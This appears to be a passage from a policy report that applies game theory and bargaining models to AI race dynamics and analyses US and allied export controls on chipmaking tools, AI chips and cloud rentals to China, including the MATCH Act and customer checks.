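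Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that regional problems are easier to solve than global ones, partly because fewer countries share them and partly because neighbours deal with each other often enough to return favours and punish breaches. By that standard, five frontier labs have better prospects of cooperating than 190 countries. Barrett also observes that countries nearly always comply with the treaties they have joined, and considers free riding the hardest problem to fix. Good compliance among the labs that signed a pledge would therefore be little evidence of whether the pledge could attract the others.

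### Formal models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a simple model of how competition affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is their enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and losing to a team whose AI succeeds is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

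If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A high *μ* also makes the race safer, because a team can't gain much by skipping precautions when skill largely decides the winner.

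Information increases the risk in this model. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk with *μ* = 1 rises from 50% to 67%. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that firms should see each other's progress sooner. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another, so knowing that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners on safety. In a repeated game, the same knowledge lets the other members punish a breach. Labs should therefore be wary of sharing information about their capabilities unless they also have some way to act on it.

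*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for a lab to speed up. In the model, three equal labs choose how much computing power to spend on research. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over two tied rivals raises that chance from 33% to 55%. Each lab also ignores most of the danger it creates, because a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' stakes but each lab counts only its own. As a result, a lab will accept a one-month delay only if it removes about 33 times as much risk as would justify the same delay under a rule binding all three.

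In this example, such a rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If one lab slows to the same pace alone, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power rather than speeding up, and the probability falls only to 57%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule does.

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a value for the importance of winning that would make the labs devote half their computing power to research, so the model isn't evidence that real labs care this much about winning. If the starting risk is 25%, the factor of 33 falls to about seven, so the result seems to depend heavily on how dangerous one thinks the race is.

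In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a system that labs would lose something valuable by leaving. A matchmaker pairs labs that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or research, and charges a fee for each deal. The deals also speed up the race, so the fee equals the expected harm from the extra speed. The fee pays for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

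Two labs could avoid the fee by dealing directly. Kapelko assumes that finding a good match and checking compliance would usually cost them more than the fee, but they might deal directly once the matchmaker had introduced them. The penalty is exclusion from later deals. Suppose each lab gains 10 from a deal, pays 2 as its half of the fee and makes one deal per period. If a lab cheats, it saves 2 once but loses 8 in every later period, so it stays if *δ* is above 0.2. That threshold is much easier to meet than the 0.57 in the earlier example. However, Kapelko's labs never promise to slow down, so the calculation leaves out a lab's main gain from breaking a slowdown.

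Kapelko proves that the fund eventually makes AI safe enough that labs no longer race at an expected loss, provided the research it pays for adds little to AI capabilities. If too much of the money improves capabilities, arranging more deals doesn't help. Kapelko also acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure the expected harm, and the matchmaker would need one to set the fee.

### How far to trust the estimates

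Nobody knows the payoffs in a real AI race, and even the type of game is often unclear. Cobben and colleagues used an AI model to match 604 risks involving several actors to six standard games, and each risk fitted about three of them on average. The labs may also disagree about which game they are in. If one lab thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race even if the others think they are in a stag hunt.

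It can still be useful to ask how large the temptation, *T*, would have to be before a member left. If *R* is 6, *P* is 3 and a lab gives the period when the others respond a weight of 0.8, it stays as long as *T* is no more than 18. Judging whether breaking away is worth more than three times as much as cooperating is easier than agreeing on an exact figure for *T*. If plausible values lie on both sides of 18, the model can't settle the question.

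Another objection is that a catastrophe would end the repetition, and with it any chance to punish a lab for leaving. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this can help cooperation if leaving causes the danger, because the disaster ends the leaver's profits too. With the payoffs above and *δ* = 0.5, staying is worth 12 and leaving 13, so a lab leaves. If racing brings a 30% chance of disaster at the end of each period, while restraint is safe, leaving is worth only about 11.6 and the lab stays. But if the same danger exists whether or not the labs restrain themselves, staying is worth only about 9.2 and the lab leaves.

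This reply doesn't work if the race ends in a decisive victory. A lab that expects to win before the others can respond has no reason to fear their response, and it may think it can win safely. The best protection is probably to keep the detection lag well below the time a lab would need to build a decisive lead.

Finally, preferences can differ within a lab or state. Fudenberg and Koh treat each firm as maximising profit, but they mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. If some of a lab's best researchers would quit when it broke an agreement, leaving would be worth less to the lab. For example, lowering *T* from 10 to 8 reduces the required discount factor from 0.57 to 0.40. Employees who own shares might instead favour leaving.

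The models can allow for this by using the decision-maker's own discount factor and payoffs, including the effects of likely reactions from staff, investors and voters. A chief executive who expects to be replaced within a year, or a government about to face an election, may care much less about later retaliation than the lab or country as a whole would.

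## Bargaining with a member that can block: the allied controls on chipmaking tools

A government or firm that would lose by joining a coalition can refuse. If nobody can take its place, the others must drop the plan or offer better terms. The third step in judging a lever is therefore to find out who can block the plan by refusing and what terms they would accept. The US government has faced this problem with the Netherlands since 2018, and later with Japan, because firms in both countries make machines that Chinese factories need to produce advanced chips.

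### The holdout problem

Economists often explain the holdout problem with land. Suppose a developer needs ten adjoining plots. Each is worth 6 to its owner, and the ten together are worth 100 to the developer, so a sale would create a gain of 40. If each owner asks for 9, everyone gains. But each owner knows that the other nine plots are useless to the developer without theirs, and may ask for 12. If all ten do, the total price is 120 and the developer gives up.

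A free rider lets the others go ahead without it. A holdout knows that they can't, and uses this to ask for more.

A unanimity rule gives every member a veto, including members that contribute little. EU sanctions, for example, need the agreement of all 27 governments. In May 2022 Hungary delayed an embargo on Russian oil for several weeks, until the others exempted oil that arrives by pipeline. Members also have a reason to exaggerate how much a plan would hurt them, since the others can't easily check.

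Each country that makes chipmaking tools can block joint controls because of its place in the supply chain, even without a formal vote. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all make machines that deposit thin films on silicon, so if two of the countries refused to sell them to a Chinese factory, the factory could try the third.

### How much leverage each member has

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gain from cooperation. In his method, players join a group one at a time, in random order, until a new arrival turns it from a failing group into a working one. A player's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which that player is the one whose arrival makes the group work.

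If all three players are essential, the group succeeds only once the last one joins. Each player joins last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the gain. The three countries that make film-depositing machines would be in this position if each could supply everything China needed.

Now suppose that A is essential but either B or C will do.

| Order of joining | Who makes the group work |
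|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A makes the difference in four orders out of six and gets two thirds. B and C get a sixth each.

The general formula also covers groups that achieve more or less depending on who belongs to them. If *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* can achieve and there are *n* players, player *i* gets the sum, over every group *S* without *i*, of

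[|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to them.

A second supplier weakens a holdout a great deal. If A and B were the only players and both were essential, each would get half. Adding C cuts B's share to a sixth, and adding a third interchangeable supplier would cut it to a twelfth. B might get even less in practice, because B and C would each rather accept a small share than lose the deal to the other.

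This applies only when the coalition needs someone to provide something. When the coalition wants to ban sales, Nikon's small share of the immersion DUV machine market makes the Japanese government another possible holdout without weakening the Dutch veto.

The Dutch government would have less bargaining power if there were a second way to enforce the ban. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's EUV machines, so the German government could in theory allow the mirrors to be exported only on condition that the machines stayed out of China. The US government would then need consent from only one of the two governments, and the Dutch share of the bargaining power would fall from a half to a sixth.

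The Shapley value measures members' leverage but is a poor forecast of what they will get. It assumes they can divide the gain freely, but a ban on selling tools gives the US government a strategic benefit and costs allied firms money.

### Outside options, delay and deadlines

John Nash's 1950 solution to two-player bargaining starts from each side's fallback, which is what it would get if they failed to agree. If the fallbacks are *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub>, the solution is the division (*x*, *y*) that maximises (*x* − *d*<sub>A</sub>)(*y* − *d*<sub>B</sub>). When the two sides are dividing a fixed sum, each gets its fallback plus half of what the deal adds. If a deal is worth 100 and neither side has a fallback, each gets 50. If A would get 40 without a deal and B would get nothing, the deal adds 60, so A gets 70 and B gets 30.

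The 40 helps A this much if A receives it for as long as the two sides disagree. If A had to end the talks for good to get it, B might ignore A's threat to leave, because A would do better by staying and taking 50. If A could get 60 by leaving, the threat would be believable, and B would have to offer at least 60.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model adds the loss from delay. The two sides take turns making offers, and each has a discount factor, as in the models of repeated games. If A makes the first offer, A's share is (1 − *δ*<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − *δ*<sub>A</sub>*δ*<sub>B</sub>). If both factors are 0.9, A gets 53%. If B becomes less patient and its factor falls to 0.8, A gets 71%.

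Delay in the talks over chipmaking tools has probably hurt the US government more than its allies, because Chinese factories could keep buying from allied firms while the talks continued. A deadline can reverse this if missing it leads to an outcome the allies dislike. An ally that expects the US to impose its own controls in five months can no longer gain much by waiting.

### From one EUV order to a three-country agreement

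In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. According to a Reuters investigation from January 2020, US officials first looked for a way to stop the sale without Dutch consent. US export law would have covered the machine if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, but an audit found that they did not.

US officials then had to persuade the Dutch government. In July 2019 they gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government let the licence lapse, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). As a result, ASML lost one early order for a machine worth about $150 million and access to a market that would probably have grown.

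On 7 October 2022 the US government, acting without its allies, required licences for American tools bound for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping those factories without permission. The toolmaker Lam Research said it expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell most of their own machines to China. By moving first, the US government showed that it was willing to let American firms lose revenue, but it gave up the chance to make its restrictions conditional on its allies adopting their own.

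The Dutch government wanted to assess the security risks itself, and its trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in January 2023 that the Netherlands would not simply copy the American rules. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, had complained a month earlier that ASML had already given up its EUV sales to China. He said American toolmakers earned 25% to 30% of their revenue in China, compared with about 15% for ASML. The Japanese government faced possible Chinese retaliation and wrote rules that did not single out China.

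Officials from the three countries reached an agreement in Washington on 27 January 2023. They published no text, so outsiders know its terms mainly from the national rules that followed. Japan began requiring licences for 23 categories of equipment in July 2023, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection, according to the market research firm TrendForce. From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion DUV machines.

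The Dutch rules left out two older immersion models, which Chinese factories could also use for fairly advanced chips. Neither ally copied the American restrictions on servicing machines that Chinese factories already owned.

ASML's annual reports put its revenue from China at about €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. ASML attributed much of the first increase to old orders, which it could finally fill because other customers had postponed deliveries. Chinese buyers also had an obvious reason to stock up before the rules tightened. The controls were only partial, and the seven months between the agreement and the first Dutch licence requirements left plenty of time to buy machines.

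### Disputes over older machines and servicing

In October 2023 the US government claimed authority over shipments of the two older DUV models to advanced Chinese factories, even if the machines contained only a small amount of American technology. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing system. ASML needed permission either way, but it now had to ask its own government. That suggests the Dutch objection was at least partly about who decides.

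A machine can also end up in a different plant from the one it was sold to. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* describes lawmakers' concern that Chinese firms buy equipment for older plants and later move it to advanced ones. A control that covers only certain factories depends on inspectors or suppliers noticing the move. A ban on sales to the whole country avoids that problem but stops sales to plants that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

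Servicing has been harder to settle. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are not allowed to service tools in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Both companies keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Without this help, some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year.

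ChinaTalk doubts that a servicing ban would halt the factories. Many of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same work for a new employer at a higher salary. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. The lasers that produce the light in DUV machines wear out, and replacements usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese firm, RSLaser, might be able to supply them instead, but nobody knows how well this would work. Chinese toolmakers are already at or near the level that advanced chips require in etching and deposition, so a ban would probably do the most damage in lithography.

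Japan risks Chinese retaliation as well as lost sales. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan restricted sales and servicing further, and that Toyota was worried about losing access to critical minerals. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Japan protested against new Chinese measures limiting Japanese exports of a chemical used in chipmaking. That dispute came amid tension over Taiwan, so it shows that China can hurt Japanese suppliers, but not that China was responding to the tool controls.

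### Claiming authority over foreign machines

The US government can use the foreign direct product rule to get around an ally's veto. The rule extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment is a product of American technology. The goods need not contain any American parts. A separate test covers foreign goods that do contain American parts, and for some chipmaking tools the US has lowered the threshold for those parts from 25% of the good's value to zero.

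The rule proved effective in 2020, when the US government applied it to chips for Huawei. TSMC, which relied on American tools and software, stopped supplying Huawei that September. The US government extended the rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024 but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. Both governments risked losing the exemption if they loosened those controls.

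A firm that defies the rule can face fines or lose access to American technology. ASML would find losing that access hard to survive, because Cymer makes its light sources in California.

The Nash bargaining solution gives a rough idea of how the rule changes what the US must offer an ally for its consent. The offer could be an exemption, an investment or help with defence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a full ban is worth 100 to the US government and costs the ally 30 in lost business, for a joint gain of 70.

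| What happens without a deal | US gets | Ally gets | Payment to the ally under a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| The US imposes a ban that works well | 60 | −40 | 15 |
| The US imposes a ban that works badly | 10 | −40 | 40 |

If nothing happens without a deal, a deal gives each side 35, which requires a payment of 65 to the ally to cover its loss and bring it up to 35. If the US can impose an effective ban, the payment falls to 15 and the deal leaves the ally at −15. The ally still signs, because refusing would leave it at −40, but it has good reason to complain because it would have been better off if the US had never raised the matter.

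Much therefore depends on how well a ban would work without the ally's help. Dutch customs officers might not look hard for breaches of a foreign law. Toolmakers could gradually replace American parts to escape US authority, and allies might be less willing to cooperate on other issues. If these problems pushed the 10 in the last row below zero, the US would do better to drop the matter, and the ally could ignore the threat.

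ChinaTalk describes a 1982 case in which the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. The allies already coordinated their export controls through a Cold War committee called CoCom, but the US had hardly consulted them about this order. European governments told their companies to resume work, and the US withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

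The outcome was different in 2018, when the US restored sanctions on Iran. The EU forbade European companies to comply, but Total, Maersk and others left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the United States. ASML's position is closer to theirs because it depends on American parts and customers, so a Dutch order to keep selling might achieve little.

China could also penalize compliance with the controls. In April 2026 its government issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. An allied toolmaker could then face penalties in China for refusing to sell and in another country for selling.

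### How the MATCH Act would work

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. According to a statement from Senate Democrats, its Senate sponsors argue that American controls on chipmaking tools are stricter than those of close allies, and that China uses front companies to get around rules aimed at particular companies. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) reports that the House version is meant to put firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same restrictions as their American competitors.

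The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a committee version from April, sets out the procedure:

- US agencies have 90 days to list the chipmaking tools and Chinese factories that matter most. They have to consider whether China already makes comparable tools in large numbers.
- They must start negotiating at once for allies to ban sales of those tools to the whole of China. Allies would also have to restrict sales and servicing at the listed factories.
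- After 240 days, the agencies either certify that every allied supplier country has done this or send Congress a list of those that have not.
- For countries on that list, the US Commerce Department must impose the controls itself. It can postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply.

The first step resembles the substitute test for an essential member. China has recently made five lithography machines a year, which would hardly count as large numbers, so ASML's DUV machines would probably be on the list. That could change as Chinese production grows.

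The bill's authority would extend to foreign goods with any controlled American content, and even to those containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost all modern machines contain such a chip.

An ally could get the American controls lifted by adopting equivalent ones. If the ally later weakened its controls, the US would have to restore its own within 60 days of establishing that this had happened. The threat of American controls would therefore remain after an agreement, which might deter an ally that had signed from issuing licences freely. The act would expire after five years.

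The bill as first introduced in the U.S. Congress gave the Commerce Department 150 days, and Stanciuc reports the same period from the Senate sponsors. The House committee's text allows three more months, which could determine whether an ally that needs to pass new legislation can act before the US does.

The bill would also limit the US government's power to loosen the controls. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by being unable to make concessions. At present a president can loosen controls as part of a trade deal, as the arguments over licences for Nvidia's chips showed. Under the law, US officials could tell both allies and China that the decision was not theirs to make. The White House has already told European officials that the bill is Congress's own initiative, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act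 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). ChinaTalk expects the administration to keep some discretion, because it could interpret the law narrowly or enforce it weakly.

### The case for pressure and the case against

Supporters of the bill can point to years of talks that left the servicing gap open. American toolmakers have lost business that their foreign competitors kept, which is hard to justify if all three governments share the same security aim. According to ChinaTalk, servicing tools in China provides up to 25% of an allied company's income. ChinaTalk also argues that the 1982 comparison is weak because the US has negotiated for years this time and because the ban threatens particular companies' profits rather than the allies' security.

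The Dutch government's main objection is that each country should set its own export rules. Stanciuc reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went much too far and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China. The Dutch cabinet is preparing for the US bill to pass while working with Brussels against it (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

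Other European leaders have backed the Dutch position. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, according to People's Daily Online. Two days later, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". At the same event, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for European solidarity with any member state under economic pressure, the Global Times reported (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*). Dutch MPs also wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider (*Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

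That argument resembles ASML's warning that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking. A ban probably would have some such effect, since Chinese factories with no other supplier would have to buy local machines and help improve them. But China is already trying to replace foreign tools, and its lithography output is tiny. A wider ban could slow Chinese chipmaking for several years and still leave China with a stronger tool industry afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much one thinks the next few years of AI development matter.

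Estimates of ASML's loss vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan expects the controls to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉, although China now provides about 20% of its sales. ASML also has many other customers, and demand for AI chips raised its third-quarter sales to a record €11.7 billion, as Quell reports. Strong sales elsewhere reduce the financial cost of Dutch consent, but they don't address the objection to American control over Dutch exports.

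The US could partly address that objection by letting the Dutch government write and administer the rules, as it did with the older DUV models. The House committee's text would allow this as long as the rules had the same practical effect. The Dutch government would then control the licences but not the policy behind them, which may not satisfy a government that wants to make its own assessment.

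### The bill in December 2026

Over the summer, senators added the bill and two other measures on chip exports to their version of the annual defence bill. In August, three conservative groups asked House leaders to keep all three in the final law (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

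The bill may still be left out of this year's defence law. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said it was too broad and needed changes, and that Congress might not consider it until 2027. Sjoerdsma planned to lobby against it in Washington on 9 and 10 December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

A postponement would let ASML keep selling and servicing machines in China while the Dutch government pressed for a narrower bill. The threat might remain, since Gallego expects enough political support to continue restricting exports of advanced chip technology. The Dutch could use the time to offer a limited servicing rule of their own, which might persuade some senators that a broader law was unnecessary. If they offer nothing and the bill passes next year, they will have only a few months to negotiate before the American controls take effect.

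## Judging controls on chips and cloud computing

US licensing of AI chips avoids the bargaining that has slowed controls on chipmaking tools, but the US government can also reverse a refusal alone. Customer checks by chip sellers and cloud providers are meant to stop China from getting or using the same chips by another route, but they depend on many competing firms.

### Six changes in under two years

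The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. After it restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell just inside them.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended chip licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy almost freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out, and most others faced caps of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each up to 2027. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies had until 15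 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The H20 restriction was even shorter-lived. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would hand over 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return, and AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. On 8 December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200 for a 25% share. The H200 has six to seven times the H20's processing performance by the measure used in US export rules.

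| Date | US decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Country-tier rule issued | Would have narrowed routes through other countries |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Country-tier rule dropped | Routes through other countries stay open |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15% of revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | H200 sales approved for 25% | Looser |
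| November 2026 | Licence required for large-scale renting to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The controls loosened without any coalition having to break up. Congress did not vote on any of these changes, and the Dutch government kept EUV machines out of China throughout. The earlier table of odds lists a 0.80 chance that a single actor keeps a lever in place for a year, which looks too high for chip licensing, at least where a president can decide alone.

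Even with permission to sell the H20, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### How Nvidia bargained

Nvidia needed licences that the US government could refuse, and it had no veto like the one the Dutch government has over a joint ban on chipmaking tools. It therefore tried to change what officials thought a refusal would achieve. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls were handing the Chinese market to Huawei, and said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share there had fallen from nearly 95% to about half. Nvidia also offered things the administration wanted. In April 2025, it announced plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States with its partners.

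Trump said he first asked for 20% of the H20 revenue and that Huang talked him down to 15%. Nvidia had already written off much of its H20 stock, so it would have gained from selling those chips even if the government had taken half the price. The administration probably settled for 15% because it wanted the sales too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 licences to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which suggests that China was bargaining over the licences as well.

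A revenue share gives the government a financial reason to approve exports. At 25%, $10 billion of H200 sales would bring it $2.5 billion, which it would forgo by refusing licences. The arrangement is also legally awkward, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration worked around this by routing the chips through the United States on their way from Taiwan and charging an import tariff there.

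A rule of 15 January set conditions on the H200 approval (Federal Register, 2026). A buyer must screen its own customers rigorously, and an independent lab must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also list any remote users from China, Russia and several other places. Most of these conditions rely on the buyer to report honestly on its own customers.

Nvidia kept its access to the White House after these deals. In *Jensen Huang hearing*, Mollman and Feldman (2026) report that Huang told senators Trump had called twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive in November 2026, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. That access has limits, though, since the government tightened the rules on renting chips during the same absence.

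### The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

For years, Chinese labs could legally rent chips they could not buy. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Guidance from June 2026 confirmed that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies needed a licence even in data centres outside China, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). But a Chinese lab could still rent chips from a Malaysian company that owned them. In August 2026, a US agency began mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026).

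The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before providing advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know the centre will supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, which is a tiny fraction of what a large frontier lab uses.

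Several details make the limit hard to get around. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers long after buying the chips. A Chinese lab that wanted 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power without a licence would have to spread it over more than 130 separate data centres, and connecting them to train one model might put them over the limit.

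Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The US government can therefore pressure the host countries without first negotiating an agreement with them.

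Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. But some suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Sellers of Nvidia chips told "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report based on two unnamed people. Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. Thousands of its B300 chips have gone up for resale since the rule took effect, and B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month.

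This is encouraging for customer checks. The many neoclouds all need chips from a few suppliers, and those suppliers would rather lose an order than anger the US government. Pressure on a stage of the supply chain with few firms can therefore discipline firms at a stage with many. That discipline might fade if officials grant licences freely or nobody is penalised.

The rule's history also shows that a government is not always a single actor. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule came out days after Huang resigned over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed,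 a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to that scandal. A control that depends on which department the president is currently listening to could loosen again when attention shifts.

### How the checks would work

A customer check starts when a company asks to buy or rent a large number of chips. The seller asks for the names of its owners and key staff and for its stated purpose, then compares the names with lists of restricted parties. It is harder to find out who controls a new company with a plausible website and a bank account in Singapore.

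Cloud providers can track how much computing power each customer uses. Ansari points out that they already keep most of the necessary records for billing, including chip-hours, chip types, network use and power draw. Under one proposal, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Software can also recognise AI training from such records. It was right 95% of the time in tests across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

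Suppose the law required providers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the US executive order of October 2023. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so such a run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. If a customer divided the work equally among five providers, each would supply about 14 million chip-hours, and none would have to report it. Only someone with all five providers' records could calculate the total. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss requiring reports from both cloud providers and AI developers, which a regulator could compare, and an international registry of AI chips.

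Location verification would help a seller or regulator find out whether a chip had moved. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 100*t* km. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply.

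A slow reply proves little, because an ordinary network delay would look the same. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. The seller would still learn that a chip had gone missing, perhaps within days. Otherwise, it might find out only if somebody inspected the building. By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software of this kind for its customers.

None of this would reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip that had stayed in Malaysia. Detecting that requires checks on users, such as those in the November rule. Even those checks leave gaps, because the rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and somebody has to make sure that chips rented for recommendations don't end up training other models.

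### When one seller does not check

Suppose a front company approaches ten cloud providers, and each has an independent 90% chance of recognizing it as a front. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the company finds a supplier 65% of the time. With 30 providers, it succeeds 96% of the time. If even one provider has enough chips and doesn't check its customers, the company is certain to succeed.

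Sharing refusals among providers would help a great deal. If the first provider to detect the company warned the others, the company would have only one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, unless it could create a new identity. Better checks by each provider would help less. Without shared warnings, the company would still find a supplier 40% of the time even if all ten providers' checks were 95% reliable.

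Three providers hold most of the market for cloud infrastructure. Amazon had 29% of spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group, though most of that spending had little to do with AI. The five largest owners of AI computing power hold 71% of it. The other 29% includes neoclouds, but also Chinese companies' own chips and other capacity that nobody rents out.

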